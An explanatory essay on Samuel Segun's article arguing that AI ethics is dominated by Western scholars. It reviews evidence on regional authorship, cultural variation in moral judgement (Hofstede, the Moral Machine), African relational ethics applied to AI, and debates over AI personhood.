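# Samuel Segun's "Critically engaging the ethics of AI for a global audience"

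## The paper and its claim that AI ethics is mostly Western

"Critically engaging the ethics of AI for a global audience" is a seven-page article by the philosopher Samuel T. Segun. It concerns who takes part in AI ethics, the study of how people should build, use and govern AI systems and what moral standing such systems might have. The journal *Ethics and Information Technology* published it online in November 2020 and in print in June 2021. It introduces a special issue, "Selected Issues in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence", whose six articles cover topics such as artificial moral agency, personhood and social robots. Springer later reissued the issue as a book. Segun edited it with Emma Ruttkamp-Bloem, head of the philosophy department at the University of Pretoria, according to its blurb on the bookselling site AbeBooks. Only the article's abstract, notes and reference list are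 freely available, so this account of Segun's reasoning relies on them and on later works that report it.

Segun earned his first two degrees at the University of Calabar in Nigeria and a doctorate in computational and AI ethics at the University of Johannesburg. He is a senior researcher at the Global Center on AI Governance, and his profile there also lists a postdoctoral fellowship at Stellenbosch University from 2021 and consulting for United Nations bodies on AI in policing and counter-terrorism.

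The article has had a moderate number of citations, with 35 listed in April 2026 by Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications. For a rough comparison from a neighbouring subject, Shrestha, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Whose fairness?*, looked up 692 papers on AI bias in a different citation database. The median was 9 citations and the mean was 93.5, raised by a few papers with thousands.

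### The argument

The abstract contains an argument in four steps:

1. Euro-American scholars have done most of the work on AI ethics so far, and Western traditions of knowledge have influenced it.
2. Social and cultural features influence how people conceive of ethics, including the ethics of AI.
3. Companies and governments will deploy AI all over the world.
4. A wider engagement with the ethics of AI, particularly from Africa, is therefore worthwhile.

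The argument depends mostly on the step about culture. If culture did not influence moral thought, it might still be unfair that scholars from a few countries do most of the writing, but the content of AI ethics would be the same whoever wrote it. Worldwide deployment makes the matter pressing because people will live with systems whose rules were worked out elsewhere.

Segun draws a mild conclusion, asking for more voices without rejecting Western ethics. The reference list includes books by Christine Korsgaard and Onora O'Neill, two leading interpreters of Immanuel Kant, alongside several works by Thaddeus Metz on African moral theory. A reader could agree with Kant about nearly everything and still accept all four steps.

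Western AI ethics is, roughly, AI ethics that draws on European and North American moral philosophy and institutions, though authors differ on what it includes. The term describes ideas, but almost all the available evidence is about places, and where philosophers work doesn't determine which tradition they draw on. A philosopher in Johannesburg can write as a Kantian, for example.

### The charge of injustice

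Besides a lack of variety, Segun alleges epistemic injustice, a concept he takes from the philosopher Miranda Fricker. In *Epistemic Injustice* (2007), Fricker described it as a wrong done to someone as a knower and distinguished two forms.

Testimonial injustice occurs when prejudice leads hearers to give a speaker less credibility than the speaker deserves. Wareham, in *Exploring diverse ethics*, an undated draft about moral philosophy in general, gives the example of listeners who doubt a person's report of a sporting event because of the person's gender. Hermeneutical injustice is a disadvantage caused by gaps in the shared concepts a group needs to make sense of its experience. In Fricker's example, women who suffered sexual harassment before there was a common term for it had trouble explaining to others, and sometimes to themselves, what was wrong.

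Segun relies on the testimonial form and, in his notes, extends it from single speakers to propositions and whole systems of knowledge, which can also lose credibility because of prejudice against the people who hold them. He sees a sign of this in how audiences often embrace the same idea once somebody else expresses it. He points to indigenous knowledge that outsiders dismissed and then celebrated after European or North American anthropologists had appropriated it. The example is well chosen because the idea stays the same while the speaker changes, so the quality of the idea can hardly explain why people received it differently.

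Later authors have taken up this criticism, including Yilma, whose *Ethics of AI in Africa* (2025) cites Segun for the view that leaving African values out of AI ethics is an epistemic injustice. Segun repeated the factual part in *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), writing that non-African scholars had driven much of the conversation about AI.

Two works in Segun's reference list show where the charge comes from. Jonathan Chimakonam's "African philosophy and global epistemic injustice" (2017) applied the idea of epistemic injustice to the standing of African philosophy, without focusing on technology. In "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" (2020), the cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane argued that Western technology companies export to Africa systems that fit Western problems and values, and that these imports stunt local products and leave the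 continent dependent on foreign software and infrastructure. Her complaint is more serious than Segun's because it concerns who owns and profits from the systems, while his article concerns who discusses their ethics. A more diverse set of journal authors would address Segun's complaint but leave much of Birhane's unresolved.

### Who writes AI ethics

One can check whether Euro-American scholars dominate the field by counting. The early counts were of guidelines, the documents in which governments, companies and other bodies set out principles for AI. Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence*, gathered 84 of them. Twenty came from the United States, 19 from the European Union and its member states, and 14 from the United Kingdom, which they counted separately. Japan followed with four. No African or South American country appeared in the sample except through international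 organisations.

Four years later, in *Worldwide AI ethics*, Corrêa, Galvão and colleagues (2023) more than doubled the sample, to 200 documents from 37 countries, and found a similar distribution. North America produced 69 of the documents and Western Europe 63, together about two thirds. Latin America produced seven and Africa one. A 2020 count cited by the Carnegie Endowment was broader, covering 214 initiatives on AI ethics, governance and social good, and found that 58% came from Europe and North America.

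These figures probably exaggerate the gap. Corrêa and colleagues could read five languages, all European in origin, and began from two existing inventories of guidelines. Their sample contains only 11 documents from China, although Chinese researchers published more AI papers than American ones in 2019, and India's share is half a percent. A method that finds so little from China and India presumably misses things in Africa too, a point Corrêa and colleagues make themselves. By the time of their review, 17 of the African Union's 55 member states had laws on data protection and privacy, Mauritius had published an AI strategy, and African scholars had written papers on AI ethics, but none of these were guidelines. The guideline counts are also out of date. For instance, they predate the African Union's 2024 AI strategy.

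There are newer figures for research papers. Gates Cambridge's *Global South voices ‘marginalised in AI Ethics’* (2025) summarises Abdullah Hasan Safir and colleagues' study of nearly 6,000 AI ethics publications between 1960 and 2024. Of the 50 leading institutions, 44 were in Europe or North America, four in Australia and two in Asia. None were in Sub-Saharan Africa, Latin America, or the Middle East and North Africa. *Ethics and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study based on the Scopus database of scholarly literature, likewise found that the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Finland were the leading countries and that few publications came from African countries.

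Tint (2026), in *NLP needs Diversity outside of 'Diversity'*, examined where researchers work in one branch of AI, the processing of human language. Tint searched the field's main archive for 15 keywords and recorded where the 50 top-ranked authors for each keyword worked. Under "ethics", half worked in Europe, 40% in North America and none in Africa. Fifty people is a small sample, and a search engine's ranking is a slightly odd way to choose them. But across all 15 keywords, which ranged from speech recognition to fairness, only two of the 750 authors worked at African institutions. The lack of Africa-based authors under "ethics" may therefore reflect language-processing research as a whole more than its ethics research.

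In their study of AI bias, Shrestha and colleagues found that first authors in the United States wrote 48.7% of the papers overall and 58.3% of those that produce general definitions of fairness and general methods for reducing bias. This most concentrated part of the field matters for Segun's case because researchers in medicine, recruitment or lending tend to borrow its definitions. India contributed the most of any country in the under-represented regions, with 20 first-authored papers, so no African country can have had more than 20.

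All these studies count by institution or country of work, so they don't identify Africans who work elsewhere. Birhane, for example, was born in Ethiopia but was working at University College Dublin when "Algorithmic Colonization of Africa" came out, so a count by affiliation would list that article under Europe. The figures are therefore better evidence about African universities than about Africans, and the number of African authors is surely higher than they suggest.

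It is also unclear what share would be right. Tint lists several standards scholars have proposed: equal numbers for each region, numbers proportional to population, or numbers that reflect how many universities a region has. Africa has more than 1.4 billion people, about a sixth of humanity. A standard based on universities would probably give it a smaller share than one based on population. One guideline in 200, or no institution among the top 50, is low by any of these standards.

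### What the counts leave open

These counts are good evidence that Africans, or at least African institutions, are under-represented in AI ethics, which is all that Segun's opening step requires. They are weak evidence that prejudice caused the under-representation, or that the under-representation has made AI ethics worse.

To show the prejudice involved in testimonial injustice, one would want a comparison like Segun's anthropological example, in which the same idea is received differently depending on who puts it forward. A journal could test for this by sending reviewers the same manuscript under two different affiliations. None of these studies made such a comparison. The closest evidence is Shrestha and colleagues' finding that, among the ten countries producing the most papers on AI bias, China and India had the lowest median citations. Readers discounting work from Asia could explain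 this, but so could a larger share of recent papers or of papers in little-read venues.

The African numbers also have more mundane explanations, which are quite plausible. In a systematic review, *AI inclusivity and the centrality of Africa*, Moletsane (2026) identifies gaps in infrastructure, a shortage of funding and unequal international partnerships as the barriers to African participation in AI. Stanford HAI's *Moving Beyond the Term "Global South" in AI Ethics and Policy* (2025) describes research and funding structures that centre on the United States. Because of these structures, many scholars feel pressure to write about the "Global South", a term that suggests very different countries are all alike. Shrestha and colleagues point out that established centres attract collaborators and citations because they are established, so an early lead can widen by itself.

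The effect of language is more puzzling. Datasets and models widely support as few as seven languages, and Tint notes that researchers whose native language is missing from them can hardly do much of the technical work. But Tint also suggests that this pushes such researchers towards work on linguistic diversity, which is close to fairness research. If so, the language barrier should raise the African share in ethics relative to the rest of the field. The sample offers faint evidence of this, since one of the two authors in Africa turned up under a fairness keyword although those keywords supplied only a fifth of the sample. But one person is too few to support a conclusion. Language affects the count of guidelines more simply, because the reviewers left out documents in languages they could not read.

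The field may still be unjust, since Moletsane reads poor funding and thin infrastructure as part of the legacy of colonial rule. But these obstacles change the kind of injustice at issue. Testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, whereas a group can suffer hermeneutical injustice without anyone having disbelieved it, if it had no part in making the shared concepts. If money and language keep African scholars out, Fricker's hermeneutical form may describe their situation better than the testimonial form Segun chose. Showing this would require naming a harm from AI that people in Africa experience and that existing AI ethics has no adequate concept for.

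Wareham cites Barry Hallen, who studied the moral and epistemological ideas of Yoruba speakers in West Africa, for direct testimony of prejudice in philosophy at large. Hallen said scholars had shown little interest in African concepts of knowledge because they presumed African thought was too unsystematic to be worth studying. This is testimonial injustice in Segun's sense. AI ethics inherited its theories and many of its scholars from philosophy, so prejudice plausibly also helps explain why AI ethics is mostly Western, but nobody has measured how much.

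The evidence that this imbalance makes AI ethics worse is suggestive at best. Shrestha and colleagues say their data do not show that methods from a few countries work less well elsewhere. They do give an example from their earlier work in Nepal, where language models displayed biases that tests developed in other countries did not fully capture. The imbalance more clearly weakens claims of global agreement. Jobin and colleagues reported a "global convergence" on five principles: transparency, justice and fairness, non-maleficence, responsibility and privacy. Their sample included no African or South American country, so the finding is about agreement among richer countries and international bodies. People in Africa and South America may well accept the five principles too, but the sample could not show whether they do.

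One objection is that the dispute overrates academic journals. Downes, a Canadian writer on education, commenting on what appears to be the study by Safir and colleagues, grants that prestigious journals and conferences neglect non-Western countries but asks in what domain that has ever been false. He doubts that the people who publish in them set the terms for anyone else, adding that "nobody put them in charge". The objection is fair for philosophy journals, whose influence on engineers is hard to trace, but it is weaker for guidelines, since many of those come from the governments and companies that regulate and build AI.

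### From a disparity to a reason

Wareham argues that even if the disparity is real, when its cause is unknown, nothing follows from it alone about what scholars should do. A disparity justifies a correction only with further premises, which have to say what is lost. Authors often treat the scarcity of African and other non-Western theories in ethics as enough reason to give them more attention. But if people born in May were scarce among writers on AI ethics, that alone would give editors no reason to seek them out.

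Wareham then supplies the premises, the most interesting of which is about evidence. Moral philosophers commonly test a theory by checking whether its verdicts match people's considered judgements about particular cases. Nearly all the theories in English-language ethics come from a small part of the world's population, and so do the judgements used to test them. Wareham writes that there is little evidence that African intuitions match Western ones. Defenders of a theory that has passed these tests should therefore be less confident in it than they are. African theories might also fit everyone's intuitions better, including Western ones, but philosophers would have to examine them to find out.

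Wareham supports this with an analogy. Europeans differ visibly from one another, yet their genetic diversity is a fraction of the world's, and sub-Saharan Africa has more genetic diversity than all other regions combined. Western moral philosophy might likewise be varied and still cover only a small part of the range of possible moral views. The analogy does not prove much, and Wareham concedes that there is no strong reason to expect moral diversity to be as great as genetic diversity. Ideas travel and merge in ways that genes do not, and a small community can find the right moral theory just as it can find the right proof. The analogy supports only the more modest claim that philosophers have not searched widely enough to know how much Western philosophy leaves out.

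The other premises are ethical. John Stuart Mill held that silencing an opinion robs humanity of the truth if the opinion is true, and of the clearer view of the truth that comes from arguing with error if it is false. Wareham extends this to a duty to seek out neglected opinions. He also counts the scarcity of African ideas as an epistemic injustice in both of Fricker's forms, and adds that a curriculum of purely Western values contributes to the alienation of black students and staff at South African universities.

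Segun's argument does well by this standard, because it includes steps about culture and worldwide deployment between the disparity and the remedy. Together with Wareham's point about evidence, these steps give a reason for wider engagement that holds even if no editor or reviewer ever acted from prejudice. This helps Segun, because prejudice is the part of his case with the least evidence from AI ethics itself. The reason is also more general than he might like, since it applies to any tradition that philosophers have neglected, in the Andes or Central Asia as much as in Africa. The claim for African thought in particular rests on the size of the continent and the near-absence of its institutions from the counts. The reason for wider engagement also depends on people in different places actually making different judgements about what AI systems should do. If they all made the same judgements,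 a narrow group of authors could speak for everyone without loss.

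## How culture shapes moral judgement about AI

To support the second step of his argument, about the influence of culture, Segun cites the Moral Machine, a large online experiment about self-driving cars, and the psychologist Geert Hofstede's comparisons of national cultures. Together they provide fairly good evidence that moral judgements differ between countries, but their evidence about Africa is much more limited.

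### Individualism and collectivism

Hofstede rated countries on several scales, the best known of which runs from collectivism to individualism. In individualist societies, people have loose ties to one another and mostly look after themselves and their immediate families. In collectivist societies, people belong from birth to close-knit groups, often extended families, that protect them in return for loyalty. The scale describes whole societies, so a country's score is weak evidence about any one person there.

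Hofstede based the scores on surveys that asked IBM employees in 1967 and 1973 what they wanted from a job. He counted wanting free time, independence and challenging work as individualist, and wanting training, good physical conditions and full use of one's skills as collectivist. It is unclear why people who want good physical conditions at work would be especially loyal to their extended families.

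Komisarof and Akaliyski (2025), in *New developments in Hofstede's Individualism-Collectivism*, list this mismatch among the weaknesses that scholars now largely accept. The data are also more than fifty years old. IBM's employees were mostly well educated and middle class, which puts them close to the average in France but in roughly the top 5% in India.

The African data were especially sparse. Hofstede pooled his respondents in Ghana, Nigeria and Sierra Leone into one West African score, and those in Ethiopia, Kenya, Tanzania and Zambia into one East African score. South Africa had its own score of 65, which put it on the individualist side.

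Newer surveys are better. Minkov and colleagues (2017), in *A revision of Hofstede's individualism-collectivism dimension*, built a new index from the answers of 52,974 people in 56 countries, using samples meant to represent each population. On the revised scores, which cover 102 countries, north-western Europe is the most individualist region, while African, Middle Eastern and South Asian countries are the most collectivist. GLOBE's *Sub-Saharan Africa*, from a separate research programme, also found strong loyalty to family and organisation in Namibia, Nigeria, Zambia, Zimbabwe and among Black South Africans.

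The revised index therefore supports the usual description of African societies as collectivist, but Japan, one of the countries Segun uses to illustrate collectivism, scores level with the United States. Komisarof and Akaliyski explain that the result depends partly on which groups count, since extended families have weakened in Japan while many people remain strongly attached to their employers. For 47 of the countries, the index is based on whether people think homosexuality, abortion and divorce are justifiable. These are moral judgements, so using such scores to show that collectivism influences morality would be partly circular.

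### The Moral Machine experiment

Visitors to the Moral Machine website saw a self-driving car whose brakes had failed and chose whom it should kill. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.6 million of these decisions, made by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories between June 2016 and December 2017. The site was available in ten languages, none of which originated in sub-Saharan Africa.

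Each session had 13 dilemmas. In each, the car could stay on course or swerve, and the characters at risk differed in features such as number, age, sex, fitness, social status and whether they were crossing legally. Because the software varied these features at random, the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices. For example, respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a young character than an old one, averaged over the other features.

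The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents' own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion made little difference. Their country made more. Awad and colleagues took the 130 countries with at least 100 respondents, sorted them by how similar their preferences were, and found three clusters:

- The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe.
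- The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia. Its respondents had a much weaker preference for sparing the young.
- The Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. Its respondents favoured the young, women and the physically fit more strongly, and humans over pets less strongly.

All three clusters gave about the same weight to sparing people who were crossing legally.

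In his notes, Segun connects the weaker preference for sparing the young among respondents in Japan, China and Saudi Arabia with the respect for elders found in collectivist cultures. Awad and colleagues suggest the same explanation. Across 87 countries, the more collectivist ones tended to have a weaker preference for the young, with a moderate correlation of about 0.4. The explanation is plausible, but Awad and colleagues measured collectivism with Hofstede's flawed scores. If Japan is really no more collectivist than the United States, something else must explain why its respondents were among the least like Americans in the experiment. The difference is also one of degree, since respondents in the Eastern cluster still tended to spare the young over the old.

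The sample is a bigger problem. Anyone who found the website could take part, and most of those who did were men, had been to college and were in their twenties or thirties. The experiment may understate cultural differences if young graduates with internet access resemble one another across borders more than they resemble older people in their own countries. The kind of person who took part may also have varied from country to country, which would create differences that have little to do with culture. Awad and colleagues raise the possibility that respondents in unequal countries favoured high-status characters because high-status people were over-represented in those samples. When they reweighted the American responses to match the US population, most results barely changed, but they did not do this for any other country.

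Only ten African countries had enough respondents for the comparison, and six are south of the Sahara: Angola, Kenya, Madagascar, Mauritius, Nigeria and South Africa. Their results differ widely. According to Quartz's *The East and West have very different ideas on who to save*, Kenya and South Africa fell into the Western cluster, where respondents strongly preferred to save children. Awad and colleagues also measured how far each country's results differed overall from those of the United States. South Africa was close to Canada, Australia and Britain on this measure, while Nigeria, Angola and Madagascar were among the countries that differed most.

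If collectivism explains the Eastern pattern, Kenya should show it too. Either respect for elders affects these choices less than Segun suggests, or the Kenyans who visited the website were not typical, and we can't tell which from the data. The differences among African countries fit Segun's later warning, in *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, against treating African ethics as homogeneous.

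Countries differ in more than culture. Respondents in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people who crossed the road illegally, presumably because they were used to seeing others break rules. This fits Segun's wording because it is a social influence on moral judgement, but an engineer could allow for it by learning about local roads and policing, without studying any moral tradition.

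Elder care may be a better test of respect for elders than the choice of whom a car should hit in a crash, because families are much more likely to face a decision about a grandparent's care. Van Norren (2022), in *The ethics of artificial intelligence, UNESCO and the African Ubuntu perspective*, suggests that using AI to look after old people may be more controversial in Africa than elsewhere, because caring for them helps to make someone a moral person. This is a philosophical argument, and it would take a survey to find out how many people share the concern.

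### Privacy in a data-sharing system

Privacy is a clearer example of how cultural differences could affect design. Hofstede treated the right to privacy as a mark of individualism, and *Three challenges for a global AI ethics* (Coeckelbergh, 2025) contrasts individual privacy in Europe with collective harmony in East Asia.

The works on China in Segun's reference list differ on Chinese attitudes to privacy. A newspaper article's title calls privacy "an alien concept in Chinese culture". In a 2005 article, Lü Yao-Huai argues that ordinary Chinese ideas of privacy had changed dramatically since the 1980s as the country opened up. A designer who relied on the newspaper article alone might build a system for attitudes that many Chinese people no longer hold.

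Van Norren finds a different combination in Ubuntu, a southern African ethic often summed up as "a person is a person through other persons". It favours openness within one's group over individual privacy, but calls for stronger protection of the group's privacy.

Suppose a village clinic uses an AI system to predict which patients will develop diabetes, and shares its records with the company that makes the software. If privacy is an individual right, each patient decides who sees their records. Relatives need the patient's permission, and the company may be allowed to have the records if the clinic removes the names and the records can't be traced to anyone.

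On the Ubuntu reading, relatives might see a patient's risk score, since they may share the risk and will probably provide the care. The village as a whole would have to agree before the clinic released the records, even with names removed, because the records could still reveal a high rate of diabetes and an insurer could then raise everybody's premiums. Engineers would have to change who can see the records, who gives consent, and how the clinic decides that data are safe to release.

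Much of this is easy to accommodate. The clinic could ask for the village's agreement as well as each patient's, and patients in Europe might welcome the extra protection too. Segun objects in a 2024 paper that companies extract data from Africa without informed consent. Both kinds of consent would help to prevent this.

The two approaches conflict over what relatives may see. If the illness were HIV instead of diabetes, a patient might have strong reasons to keep the result from the family. The designer would then have to decide whose claim comes first, and a survey of local opinion would not settle that question.

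### From different judgements to right ones

The Moral Machine has the same limitation. Respondents worldwide favoured executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people, but Awad and colleagues don't suggest that cars should do so. The preference for sparing women was weaker in countries where women and girls had worse chances of survival, a measure that includes female infanticide and sex-selective abortion. It would be odd to treat that variation as local moral wisdom. In 2017 a German ethics commission said that cars should not distinguish between people by age, despite the strong public preference for saving the young.

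Segun's second step is about how people come to their moral views, so any conclusion about how AI should behave needs a further claim. Coeckelbergh discusses relativist, universalist and pluralist answers.

For a relativist, right and wrong depend on culture, so the clinic's system should follow local norms. This removes the gap between what people judge to be right and what is right, but Coeckelbergh objects that it leaves no basis for criticism or dialogue between cultures. Relativism would also weaken Segun's charge of epistemic injustice, since a relativist could say only that Western scholars' behaviour is unjust by some cultures' standards. The patient with HIV may belong to a village, a church and a profession with different norms, and relativism does not determine which norms should count.

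Universalists hold that at least some principles apply to everyone. UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics starts from human rights and dignity, and the theologian Hans Küng proposed a minimal global ethic of dignity, rights, solidarity and peace. People everywhere share many needs, and AI can reproduce discrimination in any country, even if the victims differ. But Coeckelbergh endorses the philosopher Pak-Hang Wong's objection that Western countries have often shaped the human rights agenda and that people interpret those rights in conflicting ways. Dignity is also vague enough that people have used it to argue both for and against care robots for the elderly.

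Universalism is still compatible with Segun's argument. Even if there is one right answer, Wareham's point about evidence applies, because authors from a single culture may share mistakes that a wider group would notice.

Coeckelbergh favours pluralism, which Charles Ess and Rafael Capurro had earlier developed for the ethics of information technology. Pluralists think cultures can share some core values while interpreting them differently, and they look for these shared values through dialogue instead of fixing them in advance. In the clinic's case, people might agree that nobody may reveal a result if doing so would expose the patient to serious harm, but let each village decide what else relatives can see. Coeckelbergh adds that the rules should stay open to revision as people gain experience with AI, but he insists that cultural differences "should not be used as an excuse" to abandon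 the search for a common ethics.

Pluralism seems the most promising of these answers, but it is not fully neutral, because requiring everyone to take part in respectful dialogue is itself a moral commitment. Somebody also has to decide who speaks for a culture. If village elders negotiate the clinic's rules, the patient with HIV may have no say. Coeckelbergh also doubts that open dialogue between countries can succeed while nationalism and war are destroying trust. As a fallback, he suggests a minimal agreement on AI that states could accept out of self-interest.

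### Whose values language models reproduce

Segun (2024), citing his earlier article, claims that AI built mostly in the global north spreads those societies' values to users in Africa, whether or not anyone intends it. In *Cultural bias and cultural alignment of large language models*, Tao and colleagues (2024) tested a similar claim about language models, the systems behind chatbots. They put questions from international values surveys to five OpenAI models and compared the answers with national survey data. All five models' answers resembled those of people in English-speaking and Protestant European countries. Asking the newer models to answer as someone from a particular country improved the match for 71% to 81% of countries and territories.

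*Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin et al., 2025) tested 19 models in more than 100 languages on dilemmas based on the Moral Machine experiment, and compared their choices with people's. How closely they matched varied significantly between languages. This is weaker evidence about culture, because the human answers came from the same self-selected sample and a Nigerian, an Indian and a Canadian may all write to a chatbot in English. Companies have also released many newer models since both studies.

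Tao and colleagues' results still support Segun's worry about worldwide deployment, since a model that answers like an English-speaking or Protestant European by default will bring those values to users elsewhere. But models get their values mainly from their training text and the choices of the companies that train them, and having more African authors in ethics journals would not directly change either.

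## African ethics applied to AI, and the dispute over Ubuntu

Segun's case for wider engagement is stronger if African moral thought leads to new conclusions about AI or to better reasons for familiar ones. The most detailed theory in this debate comes from Thaddeus Metz, a philosopher at the University of Pretoria whose work Segun follows closely in his 2024 paper.

### Metz's relational theory

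Metz calls a value African if it has been prominent in many sub-Saharan societies for a long time. Not every African needs to hold it, and people elsewhere may hold it too. Segun compares this to American football, which is still American when Germans play it.

Metz's theory is a form of relational ethics, which locates value or moral standing in relationships rather than in the separate individual. Many interpreters of Ubuntu say that people should seek good relationships because that is how they become full persons. For Metz, people have dignity because they are capable of harmonious relationships, and an act is right if it respects them as beings with that capacity.

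Harmony has two parts. People identify with one another when they think of themselves as "we" and cooperate on shared goals. They show solidarity when they help and sympathise with one another. Either part can occur without the other, since colleagues may share a goal without caring about each other, and a donor may help strangers without sharing a life with them. Acts that promote division and ill will are especially wrong.

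Metz's theory resembles Kant's ethics, since both give individuals rights and forbid using them merely as means. But Kant bases dignity on rationality and autonomy. Metz holds that a person with severe dementia who can no longer reason still has moral standing, because other people can care for them and include them in a "we".

The contrast with utilitarianism is sharper. Utilitarians want to maximise total well-being and count everyone's equally. In his chapter of Okyere-Manu's *African Values, Ethics, and Technology* (2021), Metz gives four objections to programming AI this way:

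- **Dignity:** A self-driving car carries two injured passengers who will die unless it runs over a pedestrian on the way to hospital. A utilitarian car would kill the pedestrian, which violates the pedestrian's right to life.
- **Group rights:** Foreign powers enslave a small African people, and the many who profit gain more in total than the few lose. An automated weapon should still help the enslaved people resist.
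- **Family:** A household robot should save its owner's mother before a visitor, even if she is old and sick and the visitor is young and healthy.
- **Self-sacrifice:** An officer may set a weapons system to value his own life below those of two other soldiers, even if the world would be slightly better off with him alive.

These objections are reasonable but depend less on African premises than the chapter's title, "African Reasons Why AI Should Not Maximize Utility", suggests. Metz credits Anglo-American philosophers with the self-sacrifice objection and a classic example about dignity, and accepts that Kantians can make both points. Group rights and family duties may separate his view from Kant's. He says Kantians mostly explain duties to particular people by promises or benefits received, which seems an odd way to explain duties to one's mother.

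Utilitarians could also reply that few people would want a robot at home that might abandon their family, and that a world in which households can rely on their robots may be happier overall. Metz sets aside rule utilitarianism, which judges general rules instead of single acts and could support a loyal robot.

Applying African ethics to AI is still worthwhile where it overlaps with Western ethics. Metz rejects relativism. He turns to African thought because he expects any long-lived tradition to contain some insight. If people reasoning from different starting points reach the same objection, that is some evidence for it. The evidence would be stronger if Metz had not already known the Western objections when he chose which African ideas to use.

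### Three articles from the special issue

The articles in Segun's special issue vary in how much African philosophy they use. Mary Carman and Benjamin Rosman test an existing principle against African conditions, asking whether AI researchers in Africa should adopt explicability. This principle holds that people should be able to understand how an AI system decides and who answers for it. For example, someone refused a loan by a bank's AI system should be able to find out why and whom to complain to.

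Carman and Rosman's work shows that wider engagement can confirm a principle as well as challenge it. They don't assume that a principle accepted elsewhere will suit Africa, given the history of outsiders imposing values there. But they conclude that explicability can help both to make AI sensitive to African interests and values and to address technical problems in machine learning.

African philosophy is central to Wareham (2023), *Artificial Intelligence and African Conceptions of Personhood*, a reprint of the issue's article on whether AI could be a person. Wareham distinguishes two meanings of "person". In the first, found in much African thought, personhood is an achievement. President Kaunda of Zambia was praising Margaret Thatcher's character when he called her "truly a person", which confused some guests. Wareham focuses on the second, minimal sense, in which a person is any being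 with the high moral status usually given to humans.

In Metz's theory, a being has full moral status only if it can take part in communal relationships by identifying with others and caring about them, and only if humans can identify with it and care about it. A rock meets neither condition. Many wild animals meet only the second, which gives them some moral status but less than a person's.

The theory seems to favour humans, but Wareham argues that AI could qualify. People already become attached to robots and sympathise with fictional ones, so the second capacity is fairly easy to establish. The first is harder to establish, because a machine might imitate sympathy without feeling any. Wareham replies that wrongly denying moral status, as happened to slaves, is worse than wrongly granting it, as the ancient Egyptians did to cats. He adds that a machine would need to store more information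 than there are particles in the universe to fake a convincing conversation, so one that consistently seems to care probably does.

That last argument is weak. It rules out a machine that looks up every reply in a giant table, but chatbots compose sympathetic replies without one, and whether they feel anything is still unsettled. The argument from caution still holds, although caution does harm if people start sacrificing human interests for machines that feel nothing.

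In *The artificial view*, Tollon (2020) discusses moral patients, beings that are owed moral duties whether or not they can act morally themselves. Tollon criticises the philosopher Steve Torrance's "Organic View", which excludes machines because they lack sentience, the capacity to feel. Tollon objects that people rely on human-centred intuitions to decide what is sentient, and suggests looking for other grounds for moral standing. The article's abstract mentions Torrance and Peter Singer but no African thinker or concept. If the article adds an African perspective, it does so only through its authorship.

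Segun reaches a similar position from Metz's theory. In *Are Certain African Ethical Values at Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he suggests that care robots and robot nannies could enter the moral community because people identify with them, and that questions about consciousness would not apply. He doesn't discuss the problem that a company could then give its products moral standing by making them endearing, and would have a financial reason to do so. Wareham's requirement that a full person also be able to care about others limits this problem.

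### Consent to a medical AI

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to recommend cancer treatments. The system explains the options to a patient who is alone with a tablet, and it asks her to choose one. The adults in her family normally make such decisions together.

Most of this is acceptable under an ethic of individual autonomy. The patient is a competent adult, so the decision is hers. She may invite her relatives or even ask them to decide for her, but the system should involve them only if she wants it to.

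Under Metz's theory, the design is flawed even if her consent is valid, because it leaves out the people who will nurse her and perhaps pay for the treatment, treating their involvement as optional. A better system would ask early who usually takes part in decisions, explain the options to everyone, and leave time for discussion before recording a decision.

This doesn't mean the family may overrule her. Identifying with someone involves cooperation, and relatives who forced her into surgery would not be cooperating with her. Segun says that exploiting private data without informed consent disrespects a person's dignity, so his relational ethic still gives weight to individual consent.

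African practices of consensus support the same conclusion. Barrett, Okolo and colleagues (2025) write in *African Data Ethics* that elders traditionally discuss an issue until they all agree, and that the decision has to fit the morals of the individual parties as well as the common good. If the patient counts as a party, she has something close to a veto. Metz mentions a few theorists who would disagree because they appear to recognise only the rights of groups.

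Under both approaches, therefore, she must understand the treatment, nobody may impose it on her, and her family should join in if she wants them to. The hospital could satisfy both by asking her privately how to involve her relatives, holding a joint discussion, and then confirming her decision in private.

Defenders of autonomy and relational ethicists disagree when a patient doesn't want her relatives involved. A defender of autonomy would treat her wish as decisive. A relational ethicist might think she is wronging people who care about her, and that a doctor should encourage her to reconsider. But if she is afraid of a controlling husband, the relationship is not harmonious and the case for including him is much weaker. An AI system would have trouble telling these situations apart, so it should keep her illness private unless she says otherwise.

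### Segun on profit and dignity

In his 2024 paper, Segun argues that the way companies adopt AI threatens communal relationships and human dignity, two values found in nearly all versions of sub-Saharan ethics. He says companies usually want to cut costs or raise revenue, so ethics becomes an afterthought and people become a means to profit.

Some systems do harm by adding something bad, and Segun's examples include social media feeds that keep people scrolling alone and hiring software that filters out qualified applicants from disadvantaged groups. Other systems lack something that local people need. For example, during protests against the Nigerian police in October 2020, Facebook's software wrongly flagged images of abuses as false and deleted them. Segun blames rules that Facebook had developed after the 2016 American election to fight disinformation.

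The Nigerian case is good evidence that a system designed for one country can do harm in another, but any defender of free speech would object to it too. African ethics adds more to Segun's discussion of software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics often say such software is inaccurate or racially biased. Segun also objects that judging people by historical data leaves too little room for forgiveness and reconciliation, which would apply even if the software were accurate.

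Segun's evidence that AI is eroding communal values is weaker. He cites research linking social media use to depression in young adults, but it doesn't establish which causes which. A survey found that younger Africans go online more than older ones, but that doesn't show whether their values have changed. A profit motive also doesn't always work against relationships, since phone companies make money by keeping relatives in touch.

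Segun limits the term "African ethics" to ideas from sub-Saharan Africa and leaves out works of Francophone origin. In 2014 he had already criticised a "myth of unanimity", the habit of treating one African thinker's ideas as everyone's.

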